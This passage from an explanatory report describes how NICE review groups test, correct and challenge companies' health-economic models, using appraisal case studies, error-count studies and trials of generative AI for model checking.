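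Holman concluded that NICE had made only a token effort, and that it should have met Kanis and proposed that named people at each company and patient group see the data after giving their own promises of confidentiality. Kanis told the court that he would agree to such terms. He was by then Servier's witness and had publicly attacked NICE's guidance, so his willingness helped Servier's case, but NICE had never tested it by making him such a proposal. Servier also complained that NICE had wrongly dismissed one of Servier's analyses of trial data. Holman rejected that complaint, but the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2010 in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* and required a fresh decision because NICE's reasons for rejecting the analysis were inadequate.

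NICE's present rules reflect both cases. If someone challenges the confidentiality of evidence, its owner must publicly assert and justify that confidentiality, or NICE can treat the evidence as no longer confidential. Consultees can ask for the executable model once they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Under the draft rules, if the model contains material that its owner will not share even then, NICE asks the company to remove it, provided the model still works without it. Recipients may run the model only to test its reliability. They may not publish it or use it to build another, and they must delete it when the final guidance appears. The rules do not give researchers or journalists outside the appraisal a way to obtain a copy.

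## 2010 onwards, checking that the company's model works and follows the rules

Review groups re-run a company's model to correct a wrong formula, for example, or to try a different assumption. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) sorts the exploratory analyses in the reports on 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014 into four kinds. It draws on a classification of modelling errors in *Avoiding and Identifying Errors and Other Threats to the Credibility* (Tappenden and Chilcott, 2014).

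| Kind of analysis | Why the review group changes the model |
|---|---|
| Fixing errors | Something in the model is unequivocally wrong |
| Addressing violations | The model departs from the reference case, the scope or best practice, for example by leaving out an important comparator |
| Matters of judgement | Nothing is wrong as such, but the evidence is uncertain or another assumption is also reasonable |
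| Reviewer-preferred base case | The group wants to give the ICER it prefers, often by combining several of its changes |

Matters of judgement are the most common kind, and they involve assumptions that trials cannot test. Errors and violations are easier to settle. A company can usually see that a formula is wrong once someone points to the cell, so the committee can accept the correction without having to trust the reviewers' opinion.

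### Running the model and testing it

A reviewer can start by running the model with the company's own inputs to check whether it reproduces the submitted ICER. If it doesn't, the company may have changed the spreadsheet after writing the report. The reviewer then has to trace the inputs, such as prices, trial results and utilities, back to their source documents, checking the ranges around each figure as well as the averages. One modeller interviewed for *Avoiding and identifying errors in health technology assessment models* (Chilcott, Tappenden and colleagues, 2010) recalled a case in which the average was right but the confidence interval was wrong. Such a mistake can leave the main ICER unchanged but distort the analysis of its uncertainty.

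Then come logical tests. The reviewer sets an input to a value for which the right answer is known in advance, whatever the disease. NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) contains 14 such tests, which NICE's own guideline developers had used on a model of asthma treatment. The HTA Lab, the NICE unit that tries out new methods, published it as advice and not as a requirement for companies. Some of the tests are:

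| Change to the inputs | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Make all treatments equally effective | Equal health outcomes, apart from any difference in side effects |
| Set all costs to zero | Total costs of £0 |
| Set all utilities to 1 and remove the losses from side effects | QALYs equal to years of life |
| Set all utilities to zero | No QALYs |
| Set the discount rate to zero | Discounted and undiscounted results the same |
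| Set mortality to zero | No deaths |
| Shorten the period the model covers | Lower costs, QALYs and years of life |

The invented cancer medicine from the start of this report shows why one test is not enough. The new treatment gave 1.5 years of stable disease at a utility of 0.8 and 1.2 years of progressed disease at 0.5, and its ICER was £24,000. Suppose a formula for the new treatment wrongly uses 0.8 for both states. Its QALYs rise from 1.8 to 2.16, and the ICER falls to about £14,000. Setting all utilities to 1 correctly gives 2.7 QALYs for 2.7 years of life, and setting them all to zero gives none, so the model passes both tests. But if the reviewer gives the new treatment the same survival as the old one, the model still gives it 0.3 extra QALYs. Treatments with equal effects should have equal QALYs, so the model must contain a mistake.

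Reviewers can also set only the new medicine's price to zero, which should remove its purchase cost and leave the cost of other care. If some of the purchase cost remains, a formula probably contains a typed figure instead of a link to the price. The model would then give a wrong answer for any discounted price.

Six of NICE's 14 tests have an exact answer. The other eight only predict whether a result should go up or down, and a faulty model's result can move in the right direction by luck, as one of Chilcott's interviewees pointed out. These predictions also don't hold for every disease. According to the checklist, a more effective treatment should have a higher total cost and a lower ICER. This makes sense for many cancer drugs, because patients live longer and use more care, but a more effective drug may lower the total cost if it keeps people out of hospital. Chilcott and colleagues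 concluded that only tests of a model's underlying logic can prove that it contains an error, so a surprising result from any other check is a reason to look further.

A spreadsheet can pass all 14 tests and still contain a wrong number. If the published utility is 0.7 and the analyst types 0.8, every formula still works as intended, and a reviewer will find the mistake only by comparing the input with its source.

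### How errors get into models

Chilcott and colleagues interviewed 12 modellers from universities and commercial firms. When asked to define an error, they tended to describe slips and lapses, such as a typing mistake or a switch left in the wrong position. Yet less than 20% of their discussion of error types was about these, while 70% was about how a team defines the question and designs the model.

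Some of their examples were failures of communication, as when one team's modellers misunderstood data that a colleague had found for them. Others were statistical errors, such as treating a difference that is not statistically significant as proof that two treatments work equally well. Late design changes can also cause mistakes. One interviewee said that adding a new disease state to a half-built spreadsheet is so tedious that people make mistakes out of boredom.

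The modellers distinguished verification, which checks whether the spreadsheet does what its designer intended, from validation, which checks whether the model is fit for its purpose. Logical tests mainly help with verification. They can't show that a three-state model is too simple for a disease in which patients relapse and recover.

Several interviewees thought the best check was for a second person to rebuild the model independently, usually in different software, but few had the time or money for this. A modeller who rebuilds his own model is likely to repeat his own faulty reasoning, so some firms instead asked a senior colleague to try to break the model. Tedium also limited checking, and one interviewee wondered whether someone who had found nothing in a thousand lines of code would bother with the next thousand. The study relied on the recollections of 12 people and did not measure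 how often any of this happened.

### How many errors reviewers find

Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models*, counted the technical errors reported in NICE's public documents for all 41 single technology appraisals completed in 2017. Two appraisals had no errors, 19 had between one and four, 16 had between five and nine, and four had more than ten. Transcription and logic errors each made up 29% of the total, and computational errors made up 25%. All 41 models had been through at least one form of validation, so the companies had either missed these errors or checked too early to catch them.

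Earlier counts were much lower. *Technical Errors in Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Trueman and Livings, 2013) found errors in 39 of 102 appraisals, and the mapping study of the first 30 review reports found calculation errors in three. The main reason is probably that Trueman and Livings included an error only if discussion of it had reached the committee, whereas Radeva and colleagues counted errors however small. Models may also have become more complicated, or reviewers more thorough. None of the three counts includes errors that the reviewers missed.

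The final guidance mentioned errors in eight of the 41 appraisals, and the committee recommended the medicine in all eight. This is weak evidence that errors are harmless. At NICE's present approval rate of 91%, the committee would recommend all eight medicines almost half the time even if the errors had no bearing on its decisions. The company has also had the chance to correct its model by the time of the final guidance.

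### How far a correction moves the ICER

Many corrections barely change the ICER. In one cancer model quoted by Carroll and colleagues, the company had calculated a proportion from all the patients in a trial but applied it only to those still alive at a later stage. Correcting this raised the ICER by £19 per QALY. In the appraisal of pemetrexed, another cancer drug, the review group found an arithmetic error in the share of patients who went on to certain later treatments. Correcting it raised the ICER by £85, less than 1% of the increase from all the group's changes, which together raised it from £33,732 to £47,239.

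These cases are illustrations, though, and Carroll and colleagues did not choose them to represent errors in general. The invented formula error above lowered the ICER by £10,000, and a real one could do the same. Documented examples are hard to find because reviewers usually report corrections together with other changes, as Trueman and Livings also found. *Venetoclax for Treating Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia*, a review group's account of one appraisal, is typical. The group corrected how the model applied the relative effects of treatment, as well as the starting age and proportion of men for some of the patients. It also replaced the company's survival estimates for existing care and lowered a utility. The ICERs rose substantially, to £55,476 for one group of patients and £77,779 for another, but those totals do not show how much of the rise came from the corrections. Carroll and colleagues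 listed the effect of unequivocal errors on ICERs as a subject for future research.

Reviewers could provide the evidence with little extra work by reporting an ICER after making the corrections but before changing any assumptions. This would also show the committee how much of the gap between the two sides is a matter of opinion.

### Departures from the reference case and the scope

A model can be free of errors and still break NICE's rules. Discounting is a common example. By convention, analysts leave the first year's costs and QALYs undiscounted, discount the second year's by one full year, and so on. Some companies discount continuously instead. At 3.5% a year, £100 spent after 18 months counts as about £97 under the convention and £95 under continuous discounting. One of Chilcott's interviewees said that continuous discounting is not technically wrong, but that its results are not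 comparable with those of studies that follow the convention.

The company behind the model with the £19 error had also not discounted annually. When the review group did so, the extra cost rose by £736 per patient, the extra benefit by 0.019 QALYs, and the ICER by £370. The percentages given with these figures imply a starting ICER of about £16,000, so the increase was a little over 2%. The group's judgement that two periods of remission should have the same utility had a larger effect, raising the ICER by about 11%.

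A missing comparator can matter far more. Suppose the invented medicine has a second rival that costs £20,000 and yields 1.6 QALYs. Against the old treatment, at £18,000 and 1.3 QALYs, the new one still has an ICER of £24,000. Against the rival, it costs £10,000 more for 0.2 more QALYs, an ICER of £50,000. A company that leaves the rival out can do its arithmetic correctly and still report an ICER for the wrong comparison. Leaving out a comparator was the fault that reviewers recorded most often in the first 30 reports.

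A review group can quickly correct the discounting, but it can add a comparator only if it has data on how well that treatment works. If a model is bad enough, the group may decide that re-running it would add nothing. A report may therefore lack exploratory analyses because the model was very good or because it was very poor, as Carroll and colleagues noted.

*Economic Modeling Approaches in Recent NICE HTAs* reviews 44 appraisals that included economic modelling, from guidance published between January and June 2026. In two of them, NICE accepted the model only after the company had rebuilt it to resolve structural problems. The review also found that precedent and the available data usually determined the model's structure. Years earlier, Chilcott's interviewees had worried that a team copying the last model's structure would also copy its mistakes.

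### Using generative AI to build and check models

Checking is slow and repetitive, so NICE's HTA Lab tested whether generative AI could do some of it, and reported the results in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025). In one experiment, the firm Value Analytics Labs automated the 14-test checklist for the asthma model, which a health economist had already checked. A program changed the inputs, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model, compared the new results with the originals and decided whether the spreadsheet had passed.

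o4-mini's results matched the economist's on 12 tests. Another test did not apply because the cost-effectiveness model included no side effects. On the last test, which sets utilities to zero, o4-mini correctly reported a failure, because the person who set up the test had forgotten to zero the utilities that varied by age and sex. After someone fixed this, the cost-effectiveness model passed.

So o4-mini made no mistakes, but the spreadsheet had already passed the human check, and 12 correct passes are little evidence of how often the tool would detect a fault. It detected the only fault it encountered, the forgotten utilities. Planting errors on purpose would be a better trial. The exercise also did not cover tracing inputs and reading formulas, which take most of the labour, or harder tests such as swapping the two treatments' inputs.

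In a second test, Estima Scientific gave AI a written outline and a spreadsheet of inputs and used it to rebuild a model from a NICE guideline in the programming language R. Total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's GPT-4o could not complete the task. A human check of the 1,500 lines of code found three errors, but Estima attributed most of the difference in results to different assumptions. The rebuilt model led to the same conclusion about cost-effectiveness, but a difference of this size could reverse it for a medicine near the threshold.

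Value Analytics Labs also used AI to reproduce an American model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab from its published report. The copy gave $360,000 per QALY, compared with $236,000 in the original, probably because the two started from different costs at each age. The firm considered the copy good enough, since its aim was to adapt the model to the UK. A review group whose result was about 50% higher than the manufacturer's would have to find out why before going further.

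The language models in these trials date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date. More recently, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, tried to get ChatGPT 5.0 to write a working version of a model of the antidepressant venlafaxine from simple prompts and a PDF of the journal article. If this becomes reliable, review groups could build the independent second version that Chilcott's interviewees thought too expensive. It would find coding errors, but it would keep the company's assumptions if it were built from the company's description.

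The consultancy ConnectHEOR is working on automating the critique. In *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique*, Irfan, Srivastava and colleagues describe a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that reads a company's submission and NICE's scope, then drafts the kind of report and clarification questions a review group would produce. A company could use it to find weak points before the reviewers do, which might lead to fewer errors in submissions or to better-prepared defences of favourable assumptions.

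As of October 2025, NICE had not knowingly received a company model built with generative AI. In its plans for 2026/27, NICE says it believes industry is already using AI in several parts of this work. It holds the submitting organisation accountable for everything in a submission, whatever tools were used. According to NICE's *HTA Lab projects*, a company will prepare an AI-assisted version of an old submission in one pilot, and a second pilot will examine how a review group critiques such a submission, including whether it finds the errors. Neither pilot will affect live guidance.

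## 2011 onwards, replacing assumptions that trials cannot test

A model can pass every logical test and follow the reference case but still give a misleading ICER, because some of its most influential inputs describe things nobody has observed yet. For those inputs, reviewers can only substitute their own assumption and argue that it is more plausible.

Another invented example shows how much these replacements can matter. In a two-year trial, patients on the old treatment die at a rate of 0.50 a year and patients on the new one at 0.35. If the death rates stay constant, average survival is 1 divided by the rate, or 2.00 years and 2.86 years. Every patient has a utility of 0.7, and the new treatment costs £18,000 more. Without discounting, the gain is 0.60 QALYs and the ICER is £30,000, the middle of NICE's present range.

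### Survival after the trial ends

About half the patients on the new treatment are still alive when the trial stops. To estimate how long they will live, analysts fit a mathematical curve to the trial's survival data and extend it. The six standard curves differ in how the death rate changes over time.

| Curve | Death rate over time |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant |
| Weibull | Rises throughout or falls throughout |
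| Gompertz | Rises or falls by a fixed percentage each year |
| Log-normal | Rises to a peak, then falls |
| Log-logistic | Rises to a peak and then falls, or falls throughout |
| Generalised gamma | Flexible, with the exponential, Weibull and log-normal as special cases |

Several of them usually fit a short trial about equally well. Here are two curves for the new treatment in the example, both drawn through the same results at one and two years:

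| Patients alive | Exponential | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84% | 85% |
| 1 year | 70% | 70% |
| 18 months | 59% | 59% |
| 2 years | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 17% | 23% |
| 10 years | 3% | 11% |

No trial of ordinary size could tell these curves apart by the end of its second year, but average survival over 20 years is about 2.9 years on the exponential curve and 4.0 on the log-logistic. The ICER falls from £30,000 to about £20,000 if the analyst uses log-logistic curves for both treatments, and to about £13,000 if the analyst uses one only for the new treatment and keeps the exponential for the old. A curve with a long tail, in which a few patients survive for many years, tends to favour the company because most of the extra QALYs come from those patients.

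NICE's Decision Support Unit, an academic team that advises it on methods, addressed this problem in 2011 in its technical support document 14. The unit asked analysts to consider all the standard curves instead of presenting one, and to plot how the death rate changed during the trial to see which shapes were compatible with it. It then asked them to compare the curves' statistical fit, and to judge the part of each curve beyond the trial against clinical opinion and longer-term data from elsewhere. It also advised using the same type of curve for both treatments unless there was a good reason not to, which would rule out the £13,000 version of the example.

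Statistical fit alone is not enough to choose a curve, because it measures only how well each curve matches data from the trial period. NICE now asks companies to document that limitation, check whether the death rates implied by each curve are clinically plausible, and show results for alternative curves. It also accepts more flexible methods, such as cure models, which assume that some patients never die of the disease. NICE warns in its manual that some curves understate long-term uncertainty.

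Reviewers of pemetrexed, Lilly's lung cancer drug, had met the problem two years before the document appeared. *Pemetrexed for the maintenance treatment* (Greenhalgh 2010) describes how the company used the trial's own survival figures for 29 months and then an exponential curve fitted to the whole trial. The curve matched the data poorly, especially near the start and end, partly because the trial admitted only patients whom doctors expected to live at least 12 weeks, so few died early on. The review group found that the death rate became constant in both arms from the eighth month, so it fitted the exponential curve to the later data only. It estimated a survival gain of 5.58 months, slightly more than the company's 5.5.

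Reviewers sometimes find that a company has underestimated its product's benefit. In *Eribulin for Treating Locally Advanced or Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2019), Fleeman, Bagust and colleagues found that Eisai's method of joining a projected curve to the trial data understated the drug's survival gain. This made little difference over the five years in the company's base case, but more in its 20-year analysis.

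### How long the treatment effect lasts

The choice of curve also involves an assumption about how long the new treatment keeps lowering the death rate. In the example, the company assumed that the effect lasts for life. If it instead ends after two years, patients on the new treatment then die at the same rate as those on the old one. They live an average of 1.44 years during the first two years. About half are still alive at that point and live another 2.00 years on average, which adds 0.99 years to the average for the whole group. Average survival on the new treatment falls from 2.86 to 2.43 years, the gain falls to 0.302 QALYs, and the ICER rises to about £59,600.

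| Treatment effect lasts | ICER |
|---|---|
| 1 year | £101,600 |
| 2 years | £59,600 |
| 3 years | £46,200 |
| 5 years | £36,300 |
| For life | £30,000 |

In this example, the ICER is £30,000 divided by the share of patients who have died by the time the effect ends. At two years that share is about half, so the ICER roughly doubles. For the ICER to stay within NICE's upper limit of £35,000, the effect would have to last about 5.6 years. NICE calls such a figure a switching value. It helps a committee because doctors may find it easier to say whether 5.6 years is believable than to estimate the duration.

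Assuming that a treatment effect lasts for life nearly always favours the company, but assuming that it stops when the trial ends is extreme in the other direction. NICE therefore suggests testing several scenarios, in which the effect stops, fades gradually, lasts only while patients take the drug, or continues after they stop taking it if there is a clinical reason to expect that.

Some products remain good value even when reviewers replace the manufacturer's assumption. Pegcetacoplan treats a rare disease in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, and its trial compared it with the existing drug eculizumab in 80 patients for 16 weeks. The reviewers (Bresnahan, Houten and colleagues, 2023, *Pegcetacoplan for Treating Paroxysmal Nocturnal Haemoglobinuria*) doubted that its advantage would last, so they ran the model with no difference in effectiveness after one year. Pegcetacoplan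 still gave more QALYs at a lower total cost. Patients can inject it themselves and need fewer blood transfusions.

### Quality-of-life values

A higher utility makes any life-extending medicine look more cost-effective, because each extra year of life adds more QALYs. If the example's effect ends after two years and the utility is 0.65 instead of 0.7, the ICER rises from £59,600 to about £64,200. A difference in utility between the two treatments matters much more. If patients on the new treatment keep a utility of 0.7 and only those on the old one drop to 0.65, the ICER falls to about £44,800, because the new treatment also adds quality of life in every year its patients would have lived anyway.

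Lilly did something similar with pemetrexed. Patients in both arms of the trial started in the same condition, but the company gave them a utility of 0.66 on pemetrexed and 0.58 on placebo. The 0.66 was an average for patients without side effects, while the 0.58 was the published value for stable disease with fatigue. In the trial, severe fatigue was more common on pemetrexed (3.66% of patients against 0.64%). The review group recalculated both values from the side effects recorded in the trial and got 0.657 for pemetrexed and 0.663 for placebo. The ICER rose by £3,066.

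The dispute over eribulin was about the utility of progressed disease. The trial found that patients on eribulin lived longer than patients on capecitabine, but their cancer did not take significantly longer to progress. The benefit therefore came after progression, and a high utility for that period favoured the company. Eisai used 0.68, only slightly below its 0.70 for stable disease, after converting the trial's questionnaire answers with a formula from a 1990s trial in patients with much earlier disease. Fleeman and colleagues found such a small difference implausible and used a value from another study, which raised the ICER by £10,904. The highest ICER in Eisai's own tests of its inputs was also £10,904 above its base case, so Eisai had probably tried the same value but presented it as an extreme case.

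Published research rarely offers one correct utility, so a reviewer's replacement can be as debatable as the original. The eribulin committee chose a value midway between the two sides' figures. The committee appraising venetoclax, AbbVie's drug for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, had a firmer basis for rejecting the company's value. *Venetoclax for Treating Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia* reports that this value implied patients had a better quality of life than people of the same age without the disease.

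### The comparator

NICE's rules require companies to include the right comparator, but a company can do so and still choose data that underestimate how long patients on that comparator live. Early comparisons of companies' models with assessment groups' models had already found that they differed most on this point.

These assumptions are hardest to settle when no trial compared the two treatments. All three of AbbVie's venetoclax studies gave the drug to every patient, so the company used a comparison group from a trial of idelalisib, another leukaemia drug, made up of the patients who had received rituximab and a placebo. The licence for venetoclax mainly covered people for whom drugs of idelalisib's class had failed or were unsuitable, but the comparison patients had not yet taken one. The review group instead used the survival of the idelalisib patients after their disease had progressed.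 These patients matched the licence better, though the committee pointed out that any comparison between separate studies was open to bias.

In the eribulin appraisal, Eisai changed the comparator after the first committee meeting from capecitabine to an even mix of capecitabine and intravenous vinorelbine. This raised the modelled cost of existing care and lowered the review group's ICER from £82,743 to £71,649. No evidence showed that the two drugs worked equally well or that doctors used them equally often, and the committee rejected the mix.

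Reviewers may also assume that two treatments are equally effective. Pierre Fabre used a network of trials to estimate how its melanoma combination, encorafenib with binimetinib, compared with an existing pair of drugs. The estimated death rate was 11% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 23% higher. The reviewers replaced the estimates with an assumption of equal effectiveness because the differences were not statistically significant (Houten, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2020, *Encorafenib with Binimetinib*). That turned the appraisal into a comparison of prices, and the new combination was cheaper at its confidential discount.

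The committee objected to treating a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of no difference, which modellers had listed as a common error. It accepted both approaches because the differences were small. If the estimates had favoured the medicine strongly but imprecisely, setting them to zero could have made the reviewers' ICER much too high.

### Later treatments

Most cancer patients receive other drugs when the one under appraisal stops working, and those drugs affect both survival and cost. In the pemetrexed trial, 53% of patients in the pemetrexed arm and 36% in the placebo arm later received treatments that the NHS did not use, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*. If some of the survival gain came from those treatments, NHS patients would not get the full gain. Reviewers can rarely settle this doubt by changing an input, because the trial did not assign the later drugs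 at random.

Later treatment can also make a company's drug look less effective than it is. Some placebo patients in the trial took pemetrexed after their cancer progressed, and Lilly argued that this hid part of the drug's benefit. When the review group removed pemetrexed as a later treatment from both arms of the model, the ICER rose slightly instead of falling, and the group concluded that any such bias was small. NICE now advises against simply excluding patients who switch treatments, because they may differ in health from those who don't. It accepts statistical adjustments if the company justifies them.

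The cost of later care is easier to change. Eisai's model included no chemotherapy costs after a total of eight months, whichever drugs a patient had taken. Patients on eribulin lived longer after progression, so they had more time to receive further drugs, whose cost the model left out. The reviewers removed the limit, which added £11,109 to the ICER. A clinical expert told the committee that most patients would still be on treatment after eight months, and the committee agreed that the limit was implausible.

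### Drug use and costs

A company can lower the ICER by assuming that patients take less of its drug than they did in the trial that showed its benefit. Lilly's model allowed at most 17 cycles of pemetrexed, although some trial patients had received up to 55. This cap lowered the average from 8.0 cycles to 5.8 and reduced the cost, but the model left the survival gain unchanged. Lilly argued that British doctors would stop treatment sooner, at ten cycles. Clinical specialists told the committee that patients would continue for as long as they responded.

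Lilly had tested what would happen if the limit also reduced the benefit. Cutting the survival gain by 9.5% raised the ICER from £33,732 to £48,290. The review group instead kept the trial's full benefit and included the cost of all the treatment given in the trial. That and some smaller changes to drug costs brought the ICER to £43,179. This approach has an advantage over estimating how much benefit a shorter course would lose, because the trial measured both the cost and the effect of the treatment patients received.

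### Building a preferred base case

The separate effects of the changes in a preferred base case do not add up to their combined effect. In the invented example, the company's ICER was £30,000. Ending the treatment effect after two years raises it to £59,600, and reducing the utility to 0.65 alone raises it to £32,300. These increases add up to £31,900, but making both changes raises the ICER by £34,200, to £64,200, because the lower utility reduces a gain that is already smaller. The extra cost would have to fall by about £9,600, more than half of the original £18,000, to bring the ICER back to £30,000.

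In the pemetrexed report, the group published the results of making each change to the company's model separately, and then of making all the changes together.

| Change to the company's model | ICER |
|---|---|
| None | £33,732 |
| Count all treatment cycles and revise drug costs | £43,179 |
| Base utilities on side effects in the trial | £36,798 |
| Correct how survival is averaged within each cycle | £34,860 |
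| Remove double discounting | £32,091 |
| Time the discounting to match the trial | £33,640 |
| Add the cost of extra monitoring | £34,651 |
| Correct an arithmetic error | £33,817 |
| All seven | £47,239 |
| All seven, plus new analysis of individual patients' data | £51,192 |

Two of the seven changes lowered the ICER. Together, the four corrections to averaging, discounting and arithmetic reduced it by about £500, so almost all of the rise came from the assumptions about treatment cycles, utilities and monitoring. A committee member could see from the table that accepting the company's view on the number of cycles would remove most of the gap.

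Greenhalgh calls the last row the group's base case, although Carroll and colleagues later used the £47,239 figure as their example of a preferred base case. With the individual patients' data, pemetrexed's estimated survival gain was slightly larger but its QALY gain was smaller. This is probably because the group had also recalculated the number of treatment cycles, which the model used to estimate time before progression.

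Lilly responded with six revised scenarios, whose ICERs ranged from £46,137 to £50,286. The review group then amended one of them and got £56,903 using a single best estimate for each input, but £47,168 as the average of many runs with inputs drawn at random. The choice of method therefore changed the ICER about as much as some of the disputed assumptions did. NICE now wants the committee's preferred ICER to come from the random-input method where possible. The committee accepted about £47,000 as the most plausible figure and recommended the drug in June 2010, under rules that then allowed higher ICERs for life-extending treatments given near the end of life.

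The venetoclax reviewers published only combined results, which were well above the company's.

| Patients | Company's ICER | Review group's ICER |
|---|---|---|
| With a particular genetic abnormality | £39,940 | £55,476 |
| Without it | £47,370 | £77,779 |

The group's main change was to the survival estimates for existing care, but it also subtracted QALYs for side effects. The ICER rose more for patients without the abnormality, probably because the group had further objections to the survival estimates for these patients. AbbVie had calculated how much better they did on venetoclax than patients with the abnormality, then applied the same advantage to existing care, which works differently. For patients with the abnormality, the ICER was £61,120 when the comparison group was patients in whom a third drug, ibrutinib, had failed, so the choice between two reasonable comparison groups moved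 the ICER by more than £5,000. The committee preferred the review group's base case.

In the eribulin appraisal, the committee took some assumptions from each side. Ten changes by the reviewers raised the ICER from £36,244 to £82,743. The largest single effect, £14,621, came from removing a small delay in progression that the company had credited to eribulin. The reviewers removed it because the difference was not statistically significant, which was the same weak reasoning as in the melanoma case, but here it had better support. When they kept separate progression data for the first 17 months and merged the two groups only after that, their ICER fell by just £408, so the company's result had depended mostly on differences after 17 months, when few patients were still free of progression.

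Eisai's revised ICER was £50,808. The company had accepted the midway utility, raised the limit on treatment from eight months to 21, kept the delay in progression and introduced the mixed comparator. The committee accepted only the utility, which put the most plausible ICER at £69,843, and did not recommend the drug. The reviewers had reported the effect of each change, so the committee did not need to ask for another model.

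### Trastuzumab deruxtecan, assumption by assumption

The appraisal of trastuzumab deruxtecan, which ended in May 2021, shows what happens when almost everything depends on the untested part. Daiichi Sankyo submitted it for people with advanced breast cancer who had already received at least two drugs of the same general type. The main study had 184 patients and no comparison group, and only 25 of the patients had died when the company first analysed it. The model nevertheless covered 40 years, and about 95% of the QALY gain came from longer survival. Houten, Fleeman and colleagues (2023), in *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer*, went through the company's assumptions:

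| Company's assumption | Review group's objection | Effect on the ICER of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term survival follows that of patients on an older drug in another trial, improved by a fixed ratio | The patients differed, and the ratio was not constant over time | Unknown |
| The treatment effect lasts for life | No evidence for or against | Up |
| Utility before progression is 0.750, against 0.713 to 0.725 on the comparators | No evidence of a difference | Up |
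| Patients who respond still see an oncologist monthly after five years | Visits would become less frequent | Down |

The company also used a generalised gamma curve for its own drug and a Gompertz curve for capecitabine. The data came from different trials, which may justify the choice, but the example above shows how much using different curves can affect the results.

Daiichi Sankyo then supplied data from longer follow-up, by which time 35% of the patients had died, and estimated an ICER of £47,230 against capecitabine. The reviewers' scenarios produced ICERs as high as £78,142. They did not choose a preferred figure, because they thought the evidence could not show how much better the drug was than any alternative. They said neither the company's results nor their own should inform the decision. The committee partly disagreed. It found the model usable and the £47,230 estimate "not implausible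 but highly uncertain". It refused routine funding but recommended managed access while another trial collected comparative data.

### Working inside the company's model

In all of these cancer appraisals, the reviewers kept the company's basic model structure, usually with good reason. The venetoclax and trastuzumab deruxtecan groups both judged the structure appropriate, and the familiar health states make appraisals easy to compare. But the companies' models only have inputs for the factors their designers thought of.

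Lilly assumed that patients who received further chemotherapy after pemetrexed or placebo survived as long as those who did not, but individual patient data showed clear differences between the two groups. The review group analysed them separately, found that the overall survival gain was similar but much less certain, and kept the company's model structure. Lilly had also left out an analysis that varies the inputs at random. The review group had too little time to set a range for every input, so it built an approximate version that varied only two.

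The eribulin committee faced a larger gap. Patients could already get eribulin after two earlier courses of chemotherapy, so the useful question was whether it worked better before or after capecitabine. Eisai's model compared the two drugs as alternatives and could not represent their order. Changing all ten inputs the reviewers doubted would not have answered the question. Answering it would have required a model of treatment sequences and the data for it.

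A review group can use its clarification questions to ask for a different model structure, and it should when changing the inputs would not remove its objection. NICE asks companies to document their structural assumptions, such as how they divide a disease into states, and to run plausible alternatives. It also allows them to average the results of several structures. Companies sometimes rebuild their models, but there may not be enough time during the appraisal, and the company's judgement still shapes the new version.

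A review group may also refuse to produce a figure. The venetoclax group would not calculate an ICER against palliative care. AbbVie's data for palliative care seemed to come from two groups of patients with very different risks of death, and none of the standard survival curves fitted them. Seven of the 100 reports that Carroll and colleagues studied contained no new ICER. About half of the others gave a preferred base case, but even these "might still not be ideal" in the view of the groups that produced them. Refusing is more candid than adjusting a model the group does not believe in, but it leaves the committee with only the company's ICER.

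## 2016 and 2017, a count of how often the reviewers changed decisions

Individual appraisals, like those of venetoclax and eribulin, cannot show how often a review affects NICE's recommendations, so NICE commissioned a study of 100 appraisals. *The use of exploratory analyses* (Kaltenthaler, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) reports the full results, and a shorter paper by Carroll and colleagues (2017) uses the same data.

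### What the researchers counted

The researchers took the 100 single technology appraisals that NICE had most recently completed, which ran from September 2009 to September 2014. Of these, 44 were for cancer treatments, and 40 companies were involved in total. For each appraisal the researchers read the unredacted review group report that the committee had used, the clarification letter with the company's reply, the first draft guidance if NICE had issued one, and the final guidance. This came to more than 400 documents.

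A re-run of the company's model counted as an exploratory analysis only if the reviewers reported a separate ICER for it. The researchers counted the reviewers as having influenced a recommendation only if the guidance explicitly cited an exploratory analysis, or its ICER, in connection with that recommendation. The documents were often too vague to trace every analysis, so the researchers recorded only whether the committee had cited at least one. A recommendation based on six of the reviewers' analyses therefore counts the same as one based on a single analysis.

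Of the 100 reports, 93 contained at least one exploratory analysis. Those 93 contained 798 analyses, an average of about 8.5 per report, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 29.

| Kind of analysis | Reports containing it (of 93) |
|---|---|
| Matters of judgement | 83 (89%) |
| Reviewer-preferred base case | 45 (48%) |
| Fixing errors | 33 (35%) |
| Addressing violations | 17 (18%) |

The share with errors is close to what Trueman and Livings had found, 39 of 102 appraisals. Kaltenthaler and colleagues recommended that review groups report the effect of these corrections separately, and that the company recheck the corrections so both sides can agree on a corrected figure.

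Reviewers tested medicines that already looked like good value about as heavily as others, running eight or more analyses in 41% of the cases where the company's ICER was £20,000 or less and in 45% of the rest. They had little time to consult the company, because a group had to send its clarification letter about two weeks after receiving the submission. Only 36% of the 798 analyses dealt with something the letter had raised or hinted at, and the company would usually have learned of the others from the finished report.

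### From draft to final guidance

NICE issued draft guidance in 81 of the 100 appraisals. In the other 19 the committee recommended the medicine straight away, and in 15 of those the company's ICER was £20,000 or less.

The reviewers had run at least one exploratory analysis in 76 of the 81 appraisals with a draft. The committee mentioned these analyses in 74 of the 76 drafts, and they clearly influenced the recommendation in 55 of the 76 (72%). Final guidance mentioned the reviewers' analyses in 87 of 93 cases, but they clearly influenced the recommendation in 44 of the 93 (47%).

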